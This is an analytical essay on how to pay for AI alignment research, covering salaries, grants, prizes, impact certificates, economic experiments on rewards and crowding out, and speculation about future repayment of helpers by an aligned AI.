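Alignment work can pay very well. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from AI, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, can pay far more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Both figures come from the top of the market, so they don't measure the pay gap between typical researchers.

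Alignment researchers outside the companies generally earn less. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. That is less than a third of the OpenAI salary, and it funds an entire project. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026 to do alignment research, is trying to narrow the gap. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities offer, but says it won't match the equity at leading AI companies.

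A researcher who takes an alignment job at a leading company may give up nothing by doing so, in which case they need no further reward. But if someone earning $555,000 at such a company left for independent work paying $200,000, they would lose $355,000 a year before counting equity. To break even on self-interest alone, they would have to avert 35,500 microdooms a year, or 3.55 percentage points of risk.

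### Philanthropic grants

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, comes closest to a donor rich and concerned enough to pay alone. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and building up the field. The grantmaker was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. A billion dollars is about $3 for each American, and about a third of 1% of the $310 billion a year that Jones considers the minimum.

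These grants pay for people and plans before anyone knows the results. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution in July 2026. Of this, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have the wrong goals, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries.

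Some of the money is meant to bring in new people. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. We don't yet know how many mathematicians will switch to AI safety, or how many would have done so anyway.

Small contributors mostly receive this money indirectly, through an organisation that employs them. A few schemes are smaller. Resolution plans to pass part of its grant on to other researchers. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits, which researchers can use to run experiments on its model-training service but not to cover living costs.

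Large donors can also free ride on one another. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, so other donors who want this research done can leave Coefficient to pay for it. But some large donors do support the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI obtained its commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

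### Government programmes and shared funds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted.

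The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so they suited modest projects but not very small ones. In its call for proposals, the UK government welcomed people just beginning to explore the field. The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Other projects come from mathematics and cognitive science. These awards are fairly good evidence that grants can attract experts from other fields, though AISI did not report how many were new to alignment or would have done the work without a grant.

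Taxes solve the second-order problem within a country, but not between countries. The research might protect people everywhere, and less than 1% of them live in the UK. Canada and Australia have joined the fund, but most governments have not.

Private gain helps explain who else contributes. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes lack of trust as one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and alignment research as a way to overcome it. A company that sells AI benefits from that trust. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a broader reason, that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial to everyone. Rival developers also pay into the AI Safety Fund jointly with philanthropists. The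 Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients shared more than $5 million. Agreeing to pay together reduces each company's fear that its rivals will benefit without contributing, but these sums are far smaller than Coefficient's.

Government support can also be hard to predict. In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. AISI later said on the project's page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had spent months preparing for the second round would have lost that time, and may trust the next announcement less.

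### Prizes

Prizes seem like a natural way to reward small contributions because anyone may enter and the money goes to results rather than plans. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI model to report honestly what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In 2023, AI Alignment Awards held contests on how to deal with AI systems that learn the wrong goal and AI systems that resist correction. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then ran SafeBench, a contest for new tests of AI safety, and published the results in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

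| Contest | Entries | Awards | Average payment per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | 10 | 4 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize (2022) | 197 | 56 | about $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 12 | under $1,000 |
| SafeBench (2025) | nearly 100 | 8 | about $2,500 |

The last column shows what an entrant with average prospects could expect to win. One person who did not enter the AI Alignment Prize thought a winning entry would take about a month. For anyone with a reasonable salary, $2,000 is poor pay for a month of skilled work, and newcomers would expect less than the average.

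The AI Alignment Prize ended after four rounds. In *AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) wrote that the prize had stimulated good work but that participation had fallen from round to round. An organiser added in the discussion that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

The same discussion contains conflicting evidence about whether the prize drew in new work. One reader felt it mostly rewarded people who would have done the research anyway. Another went through the 16 awards and found no winner who had a full-time job in something else. But one winner replied that he had been studying and designing molecules by computer, and had developed his entry in his spare time. Another winner thought that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay, or would have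 written it much later. One defender of the prize argued that a year was too short a test, because researchers need time to build their skills and will do so only if they trust that prizes will continue.

The ELK contest attracted far more entries. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a newcomer who had won an award said the incentive was working. The payer also had a private motive. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people the Alignment Research Center might hire. For a successful entrant, the chance of a job may have been worth more than the prize. AI Alignment Awards also tried to reach newcomers and required no experience in AI safety. It offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, but the largest prize it paid was $16,000.

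A much larger prize might do better, but it would be expensive. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered prizes of up to $1 billion, and its middle estimate was that one would attract 175,000 hours of work. If $100 million attracted as many, each hour would cost about $570, or more than $1.1 million for a full-time year. The estimate is very rough, since it came from about 16 hours of research and a loose comparison with the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. Rethink Priorities was more persuasive in its concern that the people a prize attracts may not be the best researchers, because established computer scientists already earn good money and lose a lot by changing fields. Very large salaries might do more, because they pay for full-time attention.

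### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funding extends the idea of a prize to work whose form nobody specified in advance. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, argues that paying afterwards spares funders from having to guess who will succeed, and lets them keep their money invested in the meantime. But researchers may be too poor or too cautious to work for years in the hope of payment. Impact certificates try to solve this by letting an investor carry the risk. A sale would go as follows:

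1. A researcher plans a project that costs $40,000 and issues a certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for the work.
2. An investor buys the certificate, and the researcher uses the money to do the project.
3. Some time later, a funder judges how much good the work did. If it succeeded, the funder buys the certificate for $200,000. If it failed, the certificate is worthless.

If the project has a 30% chance of success, an investor who cares only about average profit will pay up to $60,000 for the certificate. The project goes ahead and the researcher takes no financial risk. The investor also has a reason to look for promising people whom grantmakers have overlooked. In principle a certificate can cover a contribution of any size, though judging a very small contribution may cost more than it is worth.

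The certificate's value depends on whether a funder eventually buys it. If the investor sees only a 50% chance of that, the certificate is worth $30,000, which no longer covers the project's cost. The funder has little reason to buy, because the work already exists, everyone benefits from it, and buying the certificate makes nobody safer. A funder would pay only to keep a promise, to show gratitude or to convince investors that it will pay again. The second-order free-rider problem is therefore worse here than with ordinary grants, which fund work that hasn't happened yet.

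Impact Markets, a project that began in the early 2020s, tried to build such a system. The organisers considered making some payments depend on humanity surviving the arrival of advanced AI. They also considered a chain of funders, in which a buyer who judged the work after a short time could sell the certificate to another who judged it later. One organiser says they worked on it for about two years but could no longer find retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founders had been major donors to work on AI risk. Some people who could distribute other donors' money were interested, but the project turned into GiveWiki.

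The failure suggests a shortage of funders, not of researchers willing to work for later rewards. That could change as new donors grow rich from AI. OscarD thinks such donors might prefer prizes, because their investments could more than double before they have to pay. But he sees alignment itself as a difficult case, because a solution to it is much harder to specify than a device for verifying how a data centre is used.

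### People who help without a reward

Many people already do alignment work without any special reward. The AI Alignment Prize winner who studied molecules spent perhaps five to ten hours a week thinking about his idea on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. Another participant also started for fun. Others accept lower salaries than they could earn elsewhere because they care about the outcome. Some of the economists and mathematicians in the Alignment Project may just find the problems interesting.

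This is good evidence against the idea that nobody will help without payment, but weaker evidence that payment is unnecessary. People who already help are the ones whose interest or concern was strong enough, and they may differ from the much larger number who stay out. A grant also doesn't always work by overcoming selfishness. An unselfish researcher still has to pay rent, and a salary can let them work forty hours a week instead of ten.

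More money may not produce more researchers quickly. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own shortage of staff limits its impact more than anything else. Yet AISI turned away more than 700 applications to the Alignment Project. Both can be true if experienced researchers are scarce but many less experienced people are willing to start. Training and a mentor may matter more for those people than a larger reward, but several participants in the AI Alignment Prize discussion thought senior researchers had little time for mentoring.

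## What experiments show about paying people to contribute

Experiments can estimate how many people would contribute without a reward by offering it to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups do. Grants and prizes for alignment work don't provide this comparison, so it's unclear how many recipients would have done the work anyway. No such experiment seems to have covered alignment work. The closest evidence comes from studies of laboratory games, charity appeals, blood donation and scientists' careers.

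### Outside rewards in the laboratory

Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, added an outside reward to the four-player public goods game described earlier. They recruited 136 people at Harvard, mostly undergraduates, who played in 34 groups. Each group stayed together for six rounds, and each player received 20 new tokens every round. In 19 of the groups, players also got a ticket for every token they gave, with a 1% chance of winning 20 tokens. A ticket was worth 0.2 tokens on average, so it reduced a player's average loss from giving a token from 0.6 tokens to 0.4.

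Such a small reward would not persuade a purely selfish player, yet average giving rose from 6.0 tokens to 10.3. The tickets cost about 2.1 tokens per player per round, or about 0.48 tokens for each extra token given. A partial reward could work because many players were already partly willing to give. Even without tickets, players gave an average of 30% of their tokens. But the stakes were low, since a token was worth 25 cents and a student who gave all 20 tokens in the round that counted gave up $3 at most.

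The participants then joined new groups for another six rounds, in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. The tickets made no clear difference to contributions in these rounds. Players gave 14.2 tokens without tickets and 15.0 with them, and the gap could easily be chance. Players who gave less than the group average received an average of 4.34 penalty points in the groups without tickets, but only 2.59 in the groups with them. Each point also changed their behaviour less in the groups with tickets. Fuster and Meier suggest that contributors who receive a reward are less angry with free riders, and that free riders feel less guilty because they have already given up the reward.

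An outside reward may therefore add little where colleagues already pressure one another to contribute. That could apply to established alignment researchers, who work in a small field and care about one another's opinions. It applies less to newcomers and strangers, who feel no such pressure.

#### Combining the laboratory studies

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 33 estimates of how rewards affect cooperation, which gives broader evidence than a study of students at one university. On average, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations, so a typical person offered a reward cooperated more than about 70% of the people who weren't offered one. The effect varied a lot between kinds of study.

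| Studies | Samples | Effect of rewards (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods games | 19 | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| Outside payer | 19 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Fellow players pay | 7 | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.80 |
| One-off games | 12 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.35 |
| Repeated games | 14 | 0.81 | 0.55 to 1.07 |

Rewards from outside payers worked about as well as rewards from fellow players, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to fund a public good from outside. But the comparison is rough, because fellow players paid the rewards in only seven samples, and Balliet and colleagues classed at least one experiment as outside-funded although its players paid the rewards themselves. They also did not compare large rewards with small ones, so a funder can't use their analysis to decide how much to offer.

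The weak result for one-off games would be discouraging if the lack of repetition caused it, because many people would help with alignment only once. But the comparison is between different studies, and the one-off games also differed from the repeated ones in other ways. For example, all the Dutch samples came from one-off games, and rewards had an effect of only 0.16 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.88 in the United States. Nationality, the design of the Dutch experiments or the lack of repetition could each explain that gap.

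Rewards that cost the payer something had an effect of 0.97, compared with 0.32 for rewards that were free to give. Balliet and colleagues think a costly reward convinces people that the payer wants the group to succeed. That may be right, but every costly reward they included came from a repeated game, so repetition may explain part of this difference too.

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) is a newer and much larger analysis, covering 2,340 estimates of cooperation from nearly 230,000 participants, but it is less specific because it groups rewards and punishments together as sanctions. Sanctions and letting people talk to one another were among the features that raised cooperation most. The coefficients in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* imply that sanctions would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 58% among players who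 keep changing partners, and to about 63% in groups that stay together. The larger effect in stable groups is consistent with the earlier results on repeated games, but punishments may account for much of it.

### Rewards from fellow players

When players have to pay for the rewards themselves, they face the second-order free-rider problem. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, tested how long people go on paying. At Indiana University, 144 students played in 36 groups of four. After ten ordinary rounds, three quarters of the groups played ten more with an extra stage in which players could spend up to six tokens on one another, while the remaining groups had no such stage. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took one from the target.

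The group-by-group results give these averages for the last ten rounds:

| Extra stage | Share of tokens given, first of the ten rounds | Average over ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 43% | 31% |
| Rewards | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| Punishments | 51% | 59% | 51% |
| Rewards and punishments | 61% | 73% | 64% |

Rewards raised contributions for most of the game, but the effect was gone by the end. Players spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards at first but only 3% in the last round, when contributions were slightly below those in the groups with no extra stage. With nine groups in each condition, that final difference could be due to chance, but the decline was consistent across the groups that could only reward.

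While the rewards lasted, a player who received one more token in rewards gave about one more token to the group in the next round. The problem was that the players who contributed most to the group also tended to pay most of the rewards, so they paid twice. The payers also targeted the rewards poorly. Players who gave far more than the others received no more in rewards than those who gave slightly more, so they had little financial reason to be exceptionally generous.

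#### Rewards that lasted

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, got a much better result with different rules. They put 192 students from the Boston area into groups of four for 50 rounds of the public goods game. After each round, players in some groups could pay 4 units to give another player 12. Contributions rose over time in these groups, where players kept rewarding one another to the end, and fell in groups without this option. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishments did, and every group in the reward condition earned more than any group in the punishment condition.

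Three changes could explain why these rewards lasted. Each reward was worth three times as much to the recipient as it cost the giver, so two players who rewarded each other each gained 8 units a round. Players kept the same identification numbers, so they could return a favour, whereas Sefton and colleagues shuffled the order in which players appeared after each round. And nobody knew which round would be the last. Rand and colleagues changed all three at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

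Rewards also helped the public good less than the higher earnings suggest. Players could earn up to 24 units a round by rewarding each other, whatever happened to the common account. In one group that stopped contributing, half of the pairs still consistently rewarded each other. By contrast, 4 of the 16 groups with no extra option reached full contributions.

Rewards alone seem to do little when partners never meet again. *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002) reports an experiment in which one person proposed how to split $2.40 with a stranger, who could sometimes pay to raise or lower the proposer's earnings. The chance of a reward barely changed the offers, the threat of punishment changed them somewhat, and the two together changed them a lot. This was a bargaining game, not a public goods game, but Sefton and colleagues also got their best results when players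 could both reward and punish.

Alignment researchers can't easily punish the 340 million Americans who don't help, but they can copy the other conditions that kept rewards going. Funding the same researchers for years, renewing good grants and setting no end date is closer to Rand and colleagues' game than offering a one-time prize. Unlike the players, though, the funder has to keep paying without receiving favours in return.

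### Matched donations and blood drives

In field experiments, people make ordinary decisions and usually don't know they are being studied, unlike students playing for a few dollars. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) worked with a politically liberal American charity that wrote to about 50,000 of its earlier donors. A third received an ordinary appeal. The others read that another donor would add one, two or three dollars to every dollar they gave. Offering a match increased the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money raised per letter by 19%, not counting the match. But a three-for-one match did no better than a one-for-one match.

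A match makes a gift do more good without paying the giver, so donors who cared about the good done per dollar should have responded more strongly when $1 delivered $4 than when it delivered $2. Donors seem to have reacted to the existence of the match rather than its size, perhaps because it showed that somebody else trusted the charity. Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched Fundraising*, found support for that explanation in an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera. Announcing that a donor had already given €60,000 raised the average gift from €74 to €132. When the letter said instead that the donor's money would match gifts one for one, the average was about €92.

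A funder who wants more small donors to alignment research might therefore attract as many with a modest match as with a generous one, or by giving publicly first. But the effect would be small in absolute terms. Even with a match, about 98% of the people on the charity's list gave nothing, even though all of them had supported it before.

Gifts to blood donors are closer to the reward in the microdoom example because the contributor keeps them. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied these gifts with the American Red Cross. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), they examined nearly 14,000 blood drives in Ohio, some of which offered T-shirts, coupons or similar items. The gifts brought in 15–20% more donors, and more valuable items had a larger effect. The share of people found unfit to donate did not rise. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), they ran an experiment with nearly 100,000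 past donors. Offers of $5, $10 and $15 gift cards raised donations at the advertised drives by about a quarter, a half and nearly three quarters, respectively.

The total supply of blood grew by less than donations at the drives with gifts, because a substantial part of the increase at those drives came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without gifts. The same could happen with alignment. A large reward for one kind of research would attract some people who had been doing another kind, and a funder who counted only applications would mistake the move for growth. The best evidence that a reward works would therefore be a rise in the number of people in the whole field.

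### When payment backfires

Crowding out occurs when payment weakens a person's own motive to contribute. The social researcher Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in 1970 by arguing that paying for blood would reduce people's willingness to donate it. If people help partly because helping is kind or admirable, a payment can make it look like a badly paid job.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) asked 180 Israeli high-school students to collect charitable donations door to door in pairs. Some pairs only heard a speech about the importance of the work. The others heard the same speech and were promised a payment equal to a share of what they collected, which the researchers paid from separate money.

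| Payment to the collectors | Average collected per pair (shekels) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 239 |
| 1% | 154 |
| 10% | 219 |

Paying 10% brought in much more than paying 1%, as economists would expect, but neither did better than paying nothing. In a second experiment, students answering intelligence-test questions did worse when paid a tiny amount per correct answer than when paid nothing, but did best when paid a larger amount. Small payments seem to remove people's original motive without giving them a strong enough new one.

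Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested Titmuss's claim by inviting 262 people in Gothenburg who had never given blood to take the health examination needed to become donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the $7 to charity. Men showed no significant change under any of the offers, and the fall under payment was not statistically significant for both sexes combined. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen people because the sample was split by offer and sex.

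#### Being seen to take the money

The option of giving the $7 away may have worked because it let people show that they weren't doing it for the money. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested this more directly in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*. Students repeatedly pressed two keyboard keys for five minutes, and the more they pressed, the more the researchers gave to a charity. Some students also earned money for themselves. Some had to tell the others afterwards how much they had raised and whether they had been paid.

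In private, payment raised the average number of key presses students made for a well-regarded charity from 548 to 740. In public, students worked harder, pressing about 900 times without payment and 814 times with it. Payment added nothing in public because onlookers could no longer tell whether a student was generous or wanted the money. Exley (2018), in *Incentives for Prosocial Behavior*, found that payment did less damage when onlookers already knew how willing a person had been to volunteer in the past. An established alignment researcher might therefore worry less than an unknown volunteer about looking greedy for accepting a good salary.

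#### How often it happens

Later and larger studies suggest that crowding out is real but unusual. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, ran a similar key-pressing task with nearly 10,000 people online. With no performance pay, people scored 1,521 points on average. Paying one cent per 1,000 points raised the average to 1,883, even though so small a payment should have been insulting enough to reduce effort. One cent per 100 points raised it to 2,029. When the money went to the Red Cross, the average was 1,907 at one cent per 100 points and 1,918 at ten cents. As with Karlan and List's match, people responded to the existence of a charitable benefit but hardly at all to its size. This was dull paid work, so most participants had little moral motive for payment to crowd out.

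The evidence on blood donation is more mixed than the Red Cross studies alone suggest. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) pooled seven studies in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* and found no clear effect of financial incentives in either direction. The Ohio results come from far more people than the Gothenburg results, but they mostly concern experienced donors, who may have had a settled view of themselves as generous, whereas the Gothenburg volunteers were deciding for the first time.

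Fuster and Meier note that in most earlier experiments only small payments reduced helping overall, which fits the sequence in the Israeli studies. The risk is greatest when a payment is small, other people can see it, and contributors would otherwise have been proud to help for free. A $20 voucher for a weekend of volunteer alignment work meets all three conditions. A full salary doesn't, because it replaces income the researcher needs and isn't seen as a tip. A prize of a few thousand dollars falls between these cases, and might lead some people to see a contest as a badly paid job when they would otherwise have enjoyed it as a hobby. For such small contributions, recognition, a useful introduction or a donation in the contributor's name may be safer than cash.

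### After the reward ends

A temporary reward could leave people more willing to help, because they have formed a habit, or less willing, because they have learned to expect payment. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found no lasting change in either direction among blood donors after a gift card offer ended, though some had brought their donation forward to collect the card.

Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports the best-known case of lasting damage from an incentive, although the incentive was a penalty. Six of the ten day-care centres studied in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were buying extra time, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The result shows that an incentive can change what people think an act means in a way that outlasts the incentive, but a study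 of ten centres in one city can't show how often this happens.

Incentives can also reduce people's trust in one another, as in experiments that Balliet and colleagues cite. Someone who contributes for a reward gives no evidence that they would do so without it. With less trust, a group may come to need the incentive more than it did at first. This is a reason not to start paying for alignment work if the payments may soon stop. Salaried researchers usually have to stop when their salary ends anyway, because they need to earn a living elsewhere, so damage to the original motive matters more for part-time volunteers, who could have continued without money.

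### How scientists respond to money

Studies of scientists' careers are a better guide than blood donation studies to the size of reward alignment research needs, because alignment research can take years of preparation, whereas anybody healthy can give blood in an hour. The career studies are observational rather than randomised, but they concern real careers and large sums.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. The US National Institutes of Health funds many projects that scientists choose themselves, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to these topics, and how the amount on offer affected who applied. Scientists whose work was already close to a topic were much more likely to apply. Attracting scientists whose work was even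 slightly less similar took substantially more funding.

The high price makes sense because a biologist who changes topic loses the use of specialised knowledge, equipment and contacts, and has to compete with people who already have what the new topic requires. Established academics also care about their own questions. A computer scientist considering a move into alignment faces the same obstacles, which support Rethink Priorities' doubt that a prize would attract the best people. A mathematician who can apply familiar methods to an alignment problem has less to lose. Funders can lower the price further by bringing the problem closer to what people already know, as the Alignment Project did with its economists. Students who haven't yet specialised should cost even less to attract, though they need more training.

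The scientists in Myers's study were competing for research budgets, which they could not simply keep as personal income. The money rewarded them by letting them do more research. Personal payments might work differently, and the figures for health research can't be used to calculate how much to pay alignment researchers.

#### Lower pay for more freedom

Scientists also give up money for things they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best researchers tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which makes comparisons between people misleading. Employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own questions offered about a quarter less pay.

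This suggests that an outside payer can reward alignment researchers partly with freedom. However, freedom would not close the largest pay gaps. Someone who earns $555,000 at a leading AI company would still need about $416,000 after accepting a quarter less, which is more than twice the $200,000 that the independent job pays in the earlier example. AI researchers, who have much better outside options, might also accept a larger or smaller discount than young biologists do.

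In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that did not let them publish. Some wanted a great deal, while others would give up publishing for little or nothing. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a nonprofit or university can attract the first group with freedom to publish and a moderate salary, while a company that keeps its alignment results secret has to pay them more. The second group will mostly choose the job that pays best, which may be in capabilities work instead.

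Paying scientists to change direction can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. Myers also found that the targeted grants went to more productive scientists, whose extra output may have more than covered the cost of attracting them. A funder of alignment research could hope for the same result. However, Myers could judge health research by its publications, but alignment has no equally good measure of whether a well-paid newcomer has lowered the risk.

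## Whether future people or an aligned AI would repay those who helped

Today's funders have limited money, and most have to choose whom to pay before anyone knows which work will matter. People living after a successful transition to superhuman AI might have an economy thousands of times larger than ours, which could eventually draw on the resources of other galaxies. They would also know that humanity had survived, and an aligned AI could search old records to work out who had helped. Some people in AI safety therefore expect these future people to repay the helpers. This would be an unseen reward, meaning that the contributor can't observe the payer or hold them to a promise before acting.

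Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, thinks people should care more about this reward than about money. In her view, superhuman AI will either kill everyone or create a utopia in which old wealth probably won't matter. She expects people to gain more from "LDT handshakes with aligned superintelligences". LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories about how to choose when others act on predictions of that choice. In the handshake, people help now because they predict that the AI will repay them, and the AI repays them because being the kind of AI that repays is what got it their help. Exchanges like this, in which the parties can't communicate and each acts on a prediction of the other, are usually called acausal trade.

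In comments on *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI*, a 2023 LessWrong conversation about investing, Leake argued that helping to slow down AI was probably the best way to earn a share. Leake reasoned that whoever eventually solves alignment will have needed the extra time, and so will owe something to those who provided it. Another reader replied that preparing for futures in which ordinary property survives was still worthwhile.

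One optimist on LessWrong puts the chance that future civilisations will spend a decent amount on rewarding past conduct at about 70% if the transition goes well. A particular helper's chance of payment would be lower. If the chance of survival is 50%, and a researcher thinks such a scheme would have a 50% chance of recognising their small contribution, their chance of payment is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 17.5%. A researcher who gave up $100,000 would then need a reward of about $570,000 to break even on average.

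### Who would get the new wealth

Whether helpers receive anything depends on how people or AI systems divide the new resources. Each of these four simple rules for dividing them would give a selfish person different reasons to act today.

| Rule for dividing resources | What a selfish person would do now |
|---|---|
| By how much people already own or control | Gather wealth and control over AI systems, even at the expense of aligning them |
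| Equally among people now alive | Try to survive, and perhaps increase the number of people who share their ideals |
| To whatever does the most good, with no preference for people now alive | Nothing special |
| By how much good people did in the past | Useful work, including alignment research |

If property rights survive, wealth will by default be divided according to who already owns it. Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI would do all the work, including founding companies, and that everybody would have equally good investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and today's inequality would last for ever. Someone who had given up $100,000 to avert a microdoom would be permanently poorer than a neighbour who had invested the same amount.

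By April 2024, Evan Hubinger had argued in *evhub's shortform* that keeping capitalism after such a transition would be catastrophic. Wages and profits encourage people to work and invest wisely, he argued, but these incentives lose their purpose once AI does both better. Competition would also favour owners who put everything into growth over those who spent some of their wealth on anyone's wellbeing. A commenter replied that giving everyone alive in 2023 an equal stake and then letting them trade might be five or ten times worse than the ideal, but not catastrophic.

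Hubinger's argument is about what ought to happen. An AI can be aligned in the sense of doing what its developers intend without wanting to redistribute wealth. If it follows its company's written instructions and existing law, property rights may survive simply because nobody has the time and power to replace them. Whether an aligned AI would repay those who helped therefore depends on who controls it and what they want.

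Few people would want a world divided wholly by past merit. Someone who did excellent research in 2026 might make poor use of a galaxy, and future generations would have done nothing to earn a share. One supporter of retroactive rewards prefers to combine them with spending on whatever does the most good. Even a small portion set aside for past helpers could be a large reward for each of them, because there are few of them.

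### What a microdoom might earn

A sceptic on LessWrong suggested taking the idea seriously only if some AI company, government or other body likely to have substantial control over the future said it would pay at least 10⁻⁸ of all reachable resources for each microdoom averted. The sceptic knew of none that had mentioned doing so.

The benchmark's arithmetic is correct. Going from certain catastrophe to certain safety averts a million microdooms, so a reward of 10⁻⁸ of the total for each adds up to 1%. If the risk started at only 50%, people could avert at most 500,000 microdooms, and the rewards would add up to at most 0.5%. An equal share for each of 8 billion people is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, so averting one microdoom would earn as much as 80 people get under equal division, which would mean dozens of galaxies at least.

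Such a huge reward might still motivate people only a little. Suppose everyone receives one equal share whether or not they helped, and each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction. A helper who averts one microdoom receives 80 more shares, which takes them from 1 share to 81, or 6.3 doublings. A reward ten times as large would take them to 801 shares, or 9.6 doublings, but would be only about one and a half times as attractive.

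A larger reward is therefore a poor substitute for a more certain one. Someone who would do the work for a guaranteed doubling of their future wealth would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 shares, if they had only a 10% chance of being rewarded. At a 3% chance they would need 33 doublings, which is slightly more than everything there is, so no reward could be large enough at that chance or a lower one.

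Many people's wants may be more limited than this. If an equal share already brings a long, healthy life and nearly everything money can buy, another 80 shares may add almost nothing to their lives. The reward would appeal more to people who want something that stays scarce, such as high rank, or who have a moral project that could use any amount of resources. They would gain influence over the future, though that prospect may also attract people willing to gamble with everyone's safety. Recognition could be a better reward for everyone else, since being among the few who helped would remain rare however rich the world became.

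### Why a payer might refuse

A future payer, like the later buyer of an impact certificate, would be rewarding finished work. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, ignoring what others predicted about the choice. On this view, a payer who cares only about keeping resources should not pay. A researcher who foresees this will expect no reward and will help only for some other reason. Everyone may then be worse off, including the payer, who might never exist.

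#### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version with numbers. A driver offers a traveller dying in the desert a lift into the city in return for $1,000, which the traveller must withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1 million.

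Once in the city, a traveller who follows causal decision theory refuses to pay, because they have nothing to gain by it. A traveller who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, also refuses, because they are already safe and would rather learn that they had kept the money. But a traveller who knows in the desert that they will refuse can't honestly promise to pay. If they promise anyway, the driver nearly always detects the lie and leaves them there.

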